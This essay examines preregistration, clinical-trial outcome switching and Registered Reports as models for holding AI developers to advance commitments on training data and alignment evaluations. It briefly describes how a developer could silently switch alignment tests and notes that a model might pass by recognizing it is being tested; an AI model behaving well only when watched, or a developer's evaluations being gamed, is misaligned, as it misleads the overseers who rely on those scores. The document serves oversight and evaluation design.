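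A definite threshold can show that an apparent success is only partial. Kirouane and Petrocheilos preregistered a reinforcement learning run meant to fix three faults in their Greek model. The run greatly reduced answers in the wrong format and stopped answers from leaking into the reasoning. The model also improved by 9.1 percentage points at thinking in English when told to, but it missed the registered target. Without that target, they could have reported the improvement as a third success.

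Finally, outsiders need a full list of runs. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a lab that preregisters every experiment and gets a positive result about once in 20 tries. Each plan may be flawless, but all the positive results could be due to luck, and readers can see this only if the lab also reports its failures. They add that users of AsPredicted, a popular preregistration website, can keep their completed forms private forever and reveal only the convenient ones. A developer could do the same with sealed commitments by publishing 20 fingerprints for 20 different data plans and opening only the one that worked. Outsiders could rule this out only if the developer accounted for every commitment it made and every run it started, including those it abandoned.

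Developers sometimes test many versions and publish the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. They counted 27 models that Meta tested there privately in one month before it released Llama 4. Meta and a few other companies could withhold the scores of versions they did not release, and nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but that does not affect their statistical point that publishing only the best of many scores inflates a model's ranking.

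### Two templates for AI

Preregistration is still uncommon in AI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI research venues do not require it and argue that they should, so that policymakers can tell solid findings from noise. Still, several groups have worked out what an AI researcher would need to register.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits pre-registration into two stages. Before training, researchers record what they want to predict, how they will construct the training and test data, what they will filter or transform, how they will measure success, and which simpler methods they will compare the model with. They then train and adjust the model as usual. Before they open the test data, they record the final method, the random seeds and other settings, any changes to the first plan, and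 whether they have already looked at the test data. The first stage covers both the data and the test, so it comes quite close to the last row of the table above, though for much smaller models than a frontier developer's.

An earlier study predicted how often other users would re-post a social media post. Using the same data, the researchers could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, but their model explained only about 35% of the variation in how many it would get. The first question was much easier because few posts reach ten re-posts. Without a plan fixed in advance, a researcher who had tried both would have been tempted to publish only the first result.

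Hofman and colleagues tried their template on six PhD students, who had 90 minutes each to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The students often listed options instead of committing to one, and several needed reminders to choose. During training, one came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. But when the researchers asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three students described going back to the test data in ways that would bias the result unless they reported it. Another pointed out that a researcher could depart from the plan without anyone noticing. The trial was tiny, but it suggests that a template alone will not stop people from reusing test data.

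*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for evaluating existing AI systems. Evaluators set their goals, choose and justify their methods, and write a project plan, which they submit to a time-stamped repository before collecting the main data. They then run the tests, analyze the results and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues are particularly worried about selective reporting by developers. They complain that recent system cards from leading companies give very little information about why the companies chose the tests they report, or whether they ran others.

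An evaluator could also register a plan after secretly running the study. Carro and colleagues suggest that feedback from an oversight body or auditor would discourage this, because even a small required change to the plan would expose an evaluator who had already run the study. They recommend specifying in advance which tests will track progress during development and which will assess the final model. An alignment claim would need this separation, since a developer that checks the same 4,000 scenarios every week will gradually fit the model to them.

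PREP-Eval doesn't cover data decisions, so a developer that followed it would settle the test in advance but could still change the training data. Carro and colleagues designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and doubt that it captures everything a large company does to evaluate a frontier model. Reporting standards don't cover advance commitments to training data either. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for describing published evaluation results and leaves commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems.

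### Can a plan improve a poor test?

Critics object that preregistration does nothing about weak theories or bad measurements, and Hofman and colleagues accept much of this. A researcher can preregister a measure that has little to do with real-world success, and keeping to the plan won't improve the measure. Alignment research has no settled theory of how training data shapes a model's values, and adding examples of misaligned AI has made models better in one experiment and worse in another. A developer that correctly predicts the effect of its data might therefore have just guessed.

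The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues more narrowly that the purpose of preregistration is to let others judge how severely a researcher tested a claim. He draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo, for whom a test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Suppose the invented developer claims that its recipe keeps the average rate of harmful choices under 10%, when the true average is 13%. A single planned run would expose the false claim about 84% of the time, but if the developer did 20 runs and reported only the best, the result would expose it only 3% of the time. The published score could be identical in both cases, so outsiders need to know how the developer obtained it.

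Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, replies that this works only if one accepts Mayo's idea of severity. Karl Popper measured severity by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true:

severity = p(evidence, given the hypothesis and background knowledge) / p(evidence, given background knowledge alone)

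If a good score has a probability of 0.9 if the developer's hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3, regardless of when the developer thought of the hypothesis or how many others it tried. Popper also wanted tests for which a serious rival theory predicts a different result. He relied on other scientists to criticize a biased researcher's claims, so he did not need to know what the researcher had privately planned.

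That position is reasonable where other scientists can run their own tests, but it is less convincing for frontier models, because outsiders usually lack the training data and computing power to repeat the work. Popper's demand for a rival theory is still a useful check on alignment tests. One rival explanation for a good score is that the model behaved well because it recognized the test. If an aligned model would get the same score, the test can't distinguish between the two explanations, even if the developer registered it years in advance. Such a test also fails Mayo's standard, since a misaligned model would probably have passed too.

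Rubin's second objection applies even on Mayo's terms. Many advocates let researchers depart from a plan for good reasons, such as switching to a more suitable statistical test when the data violate an assumption. If the study were repeated many times, different data would call for different changes, so the procedure includes an unknown number of possible tests. The risk of a false positive is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, where α is the risk for each test and k is the number of tests, so it can't be calculated without knowing k. Rubin concludes that severity is no easier to judge with a plan that allows such changes than with no plan.

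Nosek and colleagues disagree. In one of their examples, a researcher plans to study 100 infants but recruits only 60, some of whom fall asleep. If she reports what she changed and why, readers can still see which parts of the plan she kept and judge how much the changes matter. Rubin is right that readers can't calculate an exact error rate, but outsiders would rarely have one for an alignment claim anyway. It would still help them to know that a developer loosened its filter after seeing a disappointing score.

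## Trial registration and outcome switching

Medicine has the best evidence on whether people who publish a plan later admit to changing it. Many clinical trials have a dated public record of what the researchers planned to measure, which outsiders can compare with what the researchers eventually reported. These comparisons have shown that researchers often depart from their plans and rarely say so.

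### How registration became compulsory

A trial's *outcomes* are what researchers measure to judge a treatment, such as deaths or blood pressure. The *primary outcome* is the main test of whether the treatment works, and *secondary outcomes* are supporting measures. A trial registry is a public database in which researchers list both, ideally before enrolling any patients.

A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, but medical journals did more to make researchers register. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that from 2005 its member journals would consider only registered trials for publication. In 2007 Congress required certain trials to be registered and their results posted, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) explains. The Final Rule, a regulation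 in force since January 2017, sets out the details.

Registration is now common but not universal. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 362 trials published in 12 digestive and liver medicine journals from 2017 to 2021. Researchers had registered 312 of them (86%), but only 249 (69%) in advance. Even in journals that required registration, about one trial in seven was unregistered.

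Enforcement of the law has been mild. In spring 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) reports that, by the agency's count, nearly 30% of the trials that the law very likely covers had posted none. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. As of July 2026, the FDA's public list, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, showed no fine against any of the eight. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes how the agency also rejected a petition to start imposing fines. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reported that the agency sent letters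 to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

These notices cover trials that lack a registration or results, and information that someone knew to be false, but not journal articles that depart from an accurate registry entry without saying so. Journals and volunteers have been left to check for that.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Registration may have changed the results that trials report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in or after 2000, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier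 ones were.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been able to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the 25 might have looked successful, not far below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Researchers compared treatments with a placebo about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparisons probably don't account for the drop. Companies helped fund nearly all of the later trials or supplied the drugs, which would normally make favorable results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for an added treatment to help, and the Institute had become more involved in running the trials. Registration divides the trials at the same point as the year 2000, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of other changes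 around then. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the decline.

Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it had an entry before publication, but 12 of the 25 later trials in their table began before 1997, when the law that created the registry passed. The researchers can't have registered those 12 trials before starting them. Registration could still have kept them from switching outcomes if they registered before they saw the results.

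Very large trials in general also often fail to show a significant benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. That rate lies between Kaplan and Irvin's two figures, so the early heart trials may have succeeded unusually often and the later ones unusually rarely.

### The forms of outcome switching

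Suppose researchers register a trial of a sleeping pill. Their primary outcome is an insomnia score after eight weeks, and their secondary outcomes are total sleep time and daytime alertness. They could then switch outcomes in several ways, provided the article doesn't mention the change:

- **Omission:** they leave out daytime alertness.
- **Silent addition:** they report how often patients woke at night, which they never registered, as if they had always planned to.
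- **Promotion:** they present total sleep time as the primary outcome.
- **Demotion:** they list the insomnia score among the secondary outcomes.
- **Changed timing:** they report the insomnia score after four weeks instead of eight.

Shang and colleagues found at least one discrepancy in the primary outcome in 76 of the 285 trials they could compare (27%). The most common was a change in timing (32 cases), followed by omissions (21) and promotions (13).

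Researchers can also keep an outcome's name and change its definition. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The treatment appeared to cut the odds of bleeding by 77% under one definition and by only 6% under another. The p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89, so a researcher could have reported either a large benefit or no significant effect. The reanalysis did not show that the original researchers had chosen their definition based on the results, but a registry entry that listed only "bleeding" would have allowed any of the eight.

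### COMPare

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), a project at Oxford, tried to catch outcome switching as it happened by checking every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that requires researchers to report every planned outcome and explain any changes.

For each trial, the team looked for a protocol (the detailed plan) dated before the trial began. If it found none, it used the pre-trial registry entry. One researcher then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. The team counted a change as misreporting only if it was not openly declared.

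| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
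| All five | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The *BMJ* figures cover only three trials with four primary outcomes between them, so they mean little on their own. Overall, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. Researchers freely added outcomes but identified only about 14% of them as new.

The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, some only online, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print those it accepted. Only one trial received a formal correction of its outcomes.

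Editors gave various reasons for refusing COMPare's letters or rejecting its criticism. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that it lacked space for every secondary outcome, and that interested readers could compare the article with the registry and protocol themselves. *JAMA* would not ordinarily consider letters that merely pointed out missing secondary outcomes, and considered registry errors mainly a matter for the people who run the registries. Editors at *Annals* accepted the letters as online comments but disputed COMPare's approach. They wrote that planning outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship", and that the discrepancies did not change how readers should interpret the trials. They considered registry entries often vague or out of date and preferred to rely on protocols.

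The editors were right that a first plan can be wrong and that registry entries can be poor, but neither is a reason for an article to hide a change. The argument about space is weak because the average article reported more than five unplanned outcomes. *Annals* preferred protocols, but none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so outsiders could not have repeated the editors' check.

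In a second paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed the published replies from 20 teams of trial researchers. Only eight teams clearly admitted a specific discrepancy, and most of those added caveats. Some said the changes had not affected the main result, or that they had no motive to distort it. One team blamed word limits for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, though its article reported 16 results it had never planned. Three teams thought their mistake was not updating the registry afterward, which would have hidden the discrepancy.

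Two of the researchers' objections deserve more weight. One team argued that it had settled its outcomes before "unblinding", when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. A change made before then can't easily favor the treatment, because nobody yet knows how the groups compare. CONSORT still requires researchers to report such a change, but it is much less worrying than one made afterward. Another team objected that COMPare had counted each time point as a separate outcome. This method produced 21 undeclared outcomes in that trial from a few questionnaires that patients completed repeatedly. The average of 5.4 per trial therefore depends partly on how outcomes are counted.

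The individual discrepancies are in little doubt, though. The team published its working for every trial, and critics who had every reason to look for mistakes found two real ones among the 756 discrepancies.

### The record since 2024

Outcome changes remain common. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between 2017 and 2024. It compared the first and latest versions of each registry entry, then checked whether the trial researchers had acknowledged any changes.

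Forbes and colleagues found substantive changes in 51 trials (94.4%), with a median of five per trial. In 26 trials (48.1%) the changes were "high-impact", such as adding, removing or redefining a primary outcome. In 46 of the 51 trials with changes (90.2%), the researchers disclosed none of them in either the registry or the article. Forbes and colleagues recorded the changes as coming after the collection of primary outcome data had finished in 31 trials, and after publication in another 19. In the remaining trial, the researchers made the changes while still enrolling patients.

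The 94.4% figure exaggerates the problem. Forbes and colleagues counted a change as substantive if it made a definition more specific, and 61% of the trials had a clarification of this kind. All 54 trials had posted results on the registry, and having to enter numbers may have prompted some researchers to describe their measures more fully. The two raters agreed only moderately about how serious the changes were, giving the same rating in 74% of trials, with a kappa of 0.52 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The sample was also small and almost all American, so the share of trials with high-impact changes could easily be 10 points higher or lower in sleep research generally.

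About 27% of the industry-funded trials had high-impact changes, compared with 66% of the others. Forbes and colleagues suggest this is because companies have standard procedures for amending a trial and expect inspections from regulators. The comparison is small and doesn't adjust for other differences between the trials, but it is some evidence that an organization with a commercial interest in the result can still keep to its plan.

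Strikić and Pranić (2025), in *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19*, examined 122 trials from the first part of the pandemic. They report that the primary outcome changed between the first and last registry versions in 87 trials (71%). That figure may count changes rather than trials, because the same table gives 153 changes to secondary outcomes as 125% of the trials. Of the 68 trials with a journal article, 16 (24%) omitted a registered primary outcome and 24 (35%) omitted a registered secondary one.

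Prieto and colleagues reviewed the wider literature in November 2026 and cited a 2023 analysis of 89 articles, which estimated that about a third of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and between half and three quarters had one in a secondary outcome. They also cited evidence that the changes tend to help the researchers. In a 2009 study, 19 of the 23 primary-outcome discrepancies that could be assessed favored statistically significant results.

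But Prieto and colleagues stress that a discrepancy isn't proof of bias, and one review they describe found little bias. It sampled 600 trials in stroke patients and found a protocol or registry record for only 123. Of those, 110 (89%) showed no risk of biased reporting of the primary outcome, and six were at high risk. Researchers who leave a good record may be more careful, so this result tells us little about the other 477 trials. Prieto and colleagues also did not search the literature systematically, and the studies they collected define a discrepancy in quite different ways. It seems safe to conclude that undisclosed changes are common and sometimes make the treatment look better than it is, but not that most changed trials are misleading.

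Disclosing changes to registered outcomes needn't be difficult. *Unrestricted Versus Restricted Anterior Knee Displacement During Bodyweight Squat Training*, a small trial from September 2026, does it in one paragraph. The researchers had registered three primary outcomes. According to the article, they kept one, moved another to secondary status during the analysis, and used the third only to decide who could take part. The article also lists three measures that were missing from the registry's outcome fields. The researchers had specified these in a thesis protocol, but they treated the results as exploratory because the public record couldn't prove that they had done so.

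### How developers could switch alignment evaluations

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI developers switch alignment evaluations. For most models nobody could measure it, because the developer published no plan to compare with its system card. The parallel with trials therefore rests on reasoning rather than on data about AI developers.

An alignment evaluation plays much the same role as a trial outcome. Suppose the developer in the earlier invented example had named its 4,000 scenarios as the main test, to be run on the model it releases, and had also planned two secondary tests, one for lying to users and one for getting around access controls. Each form of outcome switching in trials would then have a counterpart in the developer's evaluations.

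| Form of switching | What the developer does without saying so |
|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves the test for lying out of the system card |
| Silent addition | Includes a test for flattery that it chose after seeing the model do well on it |
| Promotion | Rests its alignment claim on the access-control test, which it had planned as secondary |
| Demotion | Moves the 4,000 scenarios to an appendix of minor results |
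| Changed timing | Reports a score from before the last round of reinforcement learning, when the model did better |
| Changed definition | Keeps the scenarios but changes the instructions to the model, or what counts as harmful |

Changes to a test's timing or definition would probably be the hardest to notice, because the test's name stays the same. A developer has many more chances to make them than a trial researcher, because it can test dozens of checkpoints, each at several levels of reasoning effort and with different instructions. For instance, OpenAI ran its barrier test of GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, and outsiders can't look up whether it had always planned to report that setting.

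Blinding often keeps trial researchers from seeing how a treatment is doing until the trial ends, whereas a developer can usually see its model's evaluation scores throughout training. A developer could get similar protection by having an outside group hold the test and run it once on the finished model.

Data decisions are more like a trial's treatment than its outcomes, and there is less evidence on changes to treatments. Strikić and Pranić found that the registry's description of the treatment changed in 76 of the 122 COVID-19 trials (62%). Some of these changes may have been only in wording. Still, people seem to revise their account of what they did as well as what they measured, so a data commitment could have the same problem.

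### What a registry for training runs would need

Registration made outcome switching detectable, and Goldacre, Forbes and their colleagues could not have done their studies without dated public plans. But the researchers they studied knew that anyone could look up those plans, and most still did not disclose their changes. If developers behaved similarly, publishing a commitment would not be enough to make them keep it or admit to breaking it. Publication would mainly help people who were already prepared to check whether developers had kept their commitments.

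To make a check possible, the registry entry must also be specific enough for a later report to contradict it. Prieto and colleagues say that a complete outcome description includes the variable, when and how it will be measured, and how the researchers will analyze and combine the results. For an alignment test, that would mean specifying the exact scenarios, the model version, its instructions and reasoning effort, the grader, and the rule for turning grades into a score.

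A registry also has to keep old versions of its entries. Forbes and colleagues found so many late changes because ClinicalTrials.gov keeps a public history of each entry. If an entry was edited after publication, its latest version might match the article perfectly. Shang and colleagues compared articles with the outcomes first registered because the World Health Organization portal they used doesn't always show when an entry was changed. A sealed commitment would expose an AI developer that rewrote its plan after a training run, but only if it had a single plan to begin with. For one trial, the COMPare team found three conflicting sets of outcomes from the same period, spread across two registries and a protocol.

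Finally, somebody has to be paid to make the comparison. COMPare's researchers spent one to seven hours on each trial. They had hoped to continue after the first six weeks but gave up because of the workload and the rejected letters. The FDA doesn't publicly track which trials have met the legal duty to report, so the Bennett Institute, also at Oxford, does this on its website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which asks visitors for funding.

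Checking a training run would take longer than checking a trial, since a system card can contain hundreds of results and the evidence of data decisions is in private logs. Goldacre and colleagues point out that journals could check trials more easily than outsiders can. An editor who spots a possible discrepancy can ask the authors to explain it before publication, while an outside critic has to be nearly certain before accusing anyone. An auditor who could question a developer before it released a model would have the same advantage.

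## Registered Reports: review before the results exist

Peer reviewers usually see a study after it has finished, when it is too late to fix a bad design. For a Registered Report, before anyone knows the results, they review the plan and the journal decides whether to publish the study. Registration alone doesn't screen out poor plans, and a journal can still reject a registered study because its results are dull.

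### How the format works

*The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the usual steps. Chambers is one of the format's main promoters and edits Registered Reports at several journals.

Researchers first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with any pilot data. Reviewers check whether another expert could repeat the study from the plan, and whether the plan leaves room for undisclosed choices. They can ask for changes. If the journal is satisfied, it grants *in-principle acceptance*, a promise to publish the article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and draw reasonable conclusions. The researchers then usually register the approved plan before carrying out the study.

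After running the study, the researchers submit the plan again with the results added. Reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and explained any departures. The reviewers can't reject the article because the results are disappointing, or reopen the argument about the method. If a reviewer notices a flaw that everyone missed earlier, the researchers will normally only have to discuss it. But the plan can include quality checks that the study must pass, as long as these don't depend on the main result.

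Publishers vary in how strictly they treat departures from the approved plan. Peer Community In (2020), which organizes reviews independently of journals, asks whether its editors approved them beforehand. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* guidelines allow editors to revoke an acceptance if the departures are too large. Rejection at this stage seems rare, and Chambers and Tzavella reported none at three journals where Chambers handled the format. Either researchers kept to their plans or reviewers were lenient. In 2022 Chambers and Tzavella still listed as open questions how far finished reports depart from their plans and whether authors always disclose the departures.

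A parapsychology journal used a version of Registered Reports for 17 years, starting in 1976, without mainstream scientists noticing. The modern version began at psychology journals in 2013, and Chambers and Tzavella counted 295 journals that offered it.

Unlike preregistration, the format includes reviewers who can improve the plan while it can still change. One group of researchers wrote in Good Authority that early review had made their design "considerably sounder" and encouraged them to write about the possibility of finding nothing. They also felt that acceptance "tied our hands", because they stuck to the approved plan even after thinking of useful changes.

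Registered Reports also add a promise to publish. COMPare could catch researchers who switched outcomes, but it did nothing about their reasons for switching. Researchers whose publication is guaranteed gain much less by making their results look better.

Both additions take time. The first review typically delays a study by several months, though it can go faster. During the pandemic, *Royal Society Open Science* recruited nearly 900 scientists to review COVID-19 study plans within a day or two of accepting a request.

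### Fewer positive results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% is hard to believe, even though Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting a true effect, only 90% of the results would be positive. Some failures must be missing from ordinary articles or presented in them as successes.

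Removing bias may not explain the whole gap. Chambers and Tzavella point out that researchers with a guaranteed publication may test riskier ideas, and that the format may attract people who already reported results carefully.

Registered Reports also include many replications, which repeat earlier studies. The guest editors of an early collection, *Registered Reports*, asked only for replications in social psychology. Chambers and Tzavella say about half of the hypotheses in published Registered Reports come from original studies, so replications presumably account for most of the rest. Replications often fail. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 published claims and confirmed 55% of them.

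A rough calculation suggests that replications can't explain the whole gap. If half of the 71 hypotheses came from replications and succeeded 55% of the time, while the rest succeeded as often as those in ordinary articles, the share of positive results would be

0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 96% ≈ 76%

This is still far above 44%. Researchers may prefer to replicate findings they already doubt, which would lower the expected figure, but even a collection of only replications should reach about 55% at the usual success rate.

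Preregistration without review seems to change less. Another team compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered.

| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
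| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

The difference in effect size could easily be due to chance, but the studies clearly differed in planning. Researchers who preregistered were more likely to calculate how many participants they needed (a power analysis), and they typically recruited more.

Scheel and colleagues' 96% covers only the result for each article's first hypothesis, so it isn't comparable with the 68%, for which the team counted many results per article. The team counted differently in its two groups, using only results that matched a registered hypothesis for preregistered studies and nearly everything in the results section for the others. The researchers who ran the studies had also chosen for themselves whether to preregister. Still, earlier comparisons that did find fewer positive results in preregistered studies had included Registered Reports.

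One likely reason for the difference is that a preregistered study with a negative result can still go unpublished. If so, the promise to publish may matter more than the registration.

### Checking the word "preregistered"

The researchers had also preregistered that comparison. They departed from their plan by leaving out hypotheses that predicted no effect, but they disclosed the change and reached the same conclusion with and without those hypotheses, reporting both results. A more famous article about good research practice did not do this.

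Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues reported in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024; online 2023) that 16 new findings had held up unusually well when researchers repeated the experiments. They credited practices such as large samples and preregistration, and stated that they had preregistered all their confirmatory tests and analyses, with a link to the record. Their coauthors included Nosek and Ebersole, who had written *The Preregistration Revolution*.

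Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected that no plan covered the analysis behind the title. They found no mention in the plans of a link between rigorous practices and replicability, and no definition of replicability. The article's definition was unusual. For instance, it counted cases in which researchers had successfully repeated their own findings. Because the plans didn't define the term, the authors could have chosen this definition after seeing the data.

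The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who had worked on the template by Hofman and colleagues, followed the article's link and found two plans. The 2018 plan described an analysis that ended up in the appendix, and the 2019 plan described exploratory analyses that weren't in the article.

The journal retracted the article in 2024 after investigating for more than seven months. Hullman, whom the journal asked to review the case, quotes the retraction notice, which cites a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", contrary to what the article said. The notice also says that the authors chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

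The false statement may have been an honest mistake. According to Bak-Coleman, the authors at first couldn't say whether the analyses matched a preregistration, but thought one might be somewhere in their documentation. Hullman suggests that reviewers may have felt less need to look for it because of the reputation of authors like Nosek.

The paper's dated plans did not cover the analysis that mattered. A developer could leave the same gap, by mistake or on purpose. If the invented developer had committed only to its filter cutoff, it could truthfully advertise "data decisions fixed before training" while making an alignment claim that depended on its graders. An outsider would have to read the commitment to notice the gap.

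Registered Reports don't remove the need to check the finished article against the plan, either. Chambers and Tzavella cite a 2018 finding that only half of 70 journals offering the format required researchers to make the approved plan public. By their own later count, 87% of 213 journals did. If the plan isn't public, readers have to trust that the reviewers made the comparison.

### The format in machine learning

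Machine learning researchers have tried the format under the name "pre-registration". After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021. In *The pre-registration experiment*, NeurIPS calls the 2020 workshop a full pilot study. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues explain in *The pre-registration workshop* that researchers are under pressure to beat the best existing score and often omit negative results, so other groups waste time reproducing them.

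Authors submitted proposals without experimental results, and reviewers judged the argument and the design. According to the 2021 workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors learned in October whether the organizers had accepted their proposals and had until the following May to submit results. In the second review, reviewers would look for a "good-faith attempt" to complete the planned experiments, which seems less strict than the psychology journals' rules.

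*NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, edited by Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, collects the 23 papers from the 2020 workshop. In 2021 the organizers accepted ten proposals, but the bibliography site dblp's page for the *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists results papers for only three of them. Acceptance in principle binds the publisher but can't make researchers finish, and the other seven teams may have run out of time, lost interest or published elsewhere.

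The format hasn't spread much in the field since. Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, checked 20 leading AI journals and found none that offered it. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) names one journal, on recommender systems, that allows preregistration. *Position* (2024), which calls for more negative results in machine learning, still presents two-phase review as an idea for discussion. In 2026 NeurIPS invited papers that reproduce published claims, but these check the claims only after publication.

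Despite his paper's title, Gundersen concluded that he could not make a case against Registered Reports. He did think they were unsuitable for theory, exploratory work and new ideas that researchers want to publish quickly. They also fit badly with conferences that have one deadline a year.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) strengthens the objections. It is a dialogue between two invented philosophers about natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. The skeptic argues that researchers can explore first and then register only the ideas that already look promising. A clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registration, when the first patient receives a treatment, but language researchers mostly reuse existing datasets and so have no such deadline. A large training run is more like a trial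 because it has a definite start, although the developer will have done smaller experiments beforehand.

The skeptic also doubts that a promise to publish negative results is worth much. A researcher needs only one successful setting to show that a technique can help, but would have to try a great many to show that it doesn't. This is a good point about research on general techniques, but it applies less to an alignment claim about one particular model, which a single well-designed test could contradict.

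Another worry, more directly relevant to developers, is that people who have publicly predicted success may become attached to the prediction and interpret ambiguous results in its favor. A company that had announced its data plan as a way to make its model safer would have money as well as pride at stake.

Søgaard and colleagues conclude that most language research doesn't need peer-reviewed preregistration, because mistakes do little harm and other researchers soon correct them. They would require it only where errors are seriously harmful. But they might make an exception for work that others can't easily repeat: "Pretraining very large language models should maybe be required to preregister". They suggest including questions about the computing power needed for pretraining in the preregistration form, and about the demographics of data sources and annotators in the form for new datasets.

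Early review may also save money. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), the proposal by van Miltenburg and colleagues that prompted the dialogue, notes that reviewers may catch a design flaw before researchers run an expensive study. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that early feedback will be particularly useful as computing costs rise.

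### Reviewing a data plan before training

Nobody seems to have applied the format to the data for a large training run, so the following sketch is based on how journals use it.

The reviewers would have to understand how data shapes models, and the developer would have to trust them with confidential plans. Reviewers shouldn't work for the developer or a competitor. External auditors, government testing institutes and academics under confidentiality agreements could qualify. For the early collection of replications, the editors invited an author of each original study to review the plan, which let the person most likely to object do so before the results were known. A developer could similarly invite a known critic of its safety work.

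Reviewers of the invented developer's plan might ask for several changes:

- **The filter:** at a cutoff of 0.8, the filter in the earlier example missed 3,000 of 10,000 unwanted documents. Reviewers could ask for a stricter cutoff or a better classifier.
- **The synthetic documents:** they could ask whether these show difficult decisions or just friendly robots, and have the developer set aside some test scenarios that no document resembles.
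- **Fine-tuning:** the plan doesn't mention it, although Baines and colleagues reversed a model's behavior by changing 164 fine-tuning examples. Reviewers could refuse to approve the plan until it covered this stage.
- **A comparison:** if the developer wants to credit the synthetic documents for good behavior, it could train two small models, one with them and one without.
- **A check on the test:** the developer could first give the 4,000 scenarios to a model that it has deliberately trained to misbehave. If that model passes, the test is no good.

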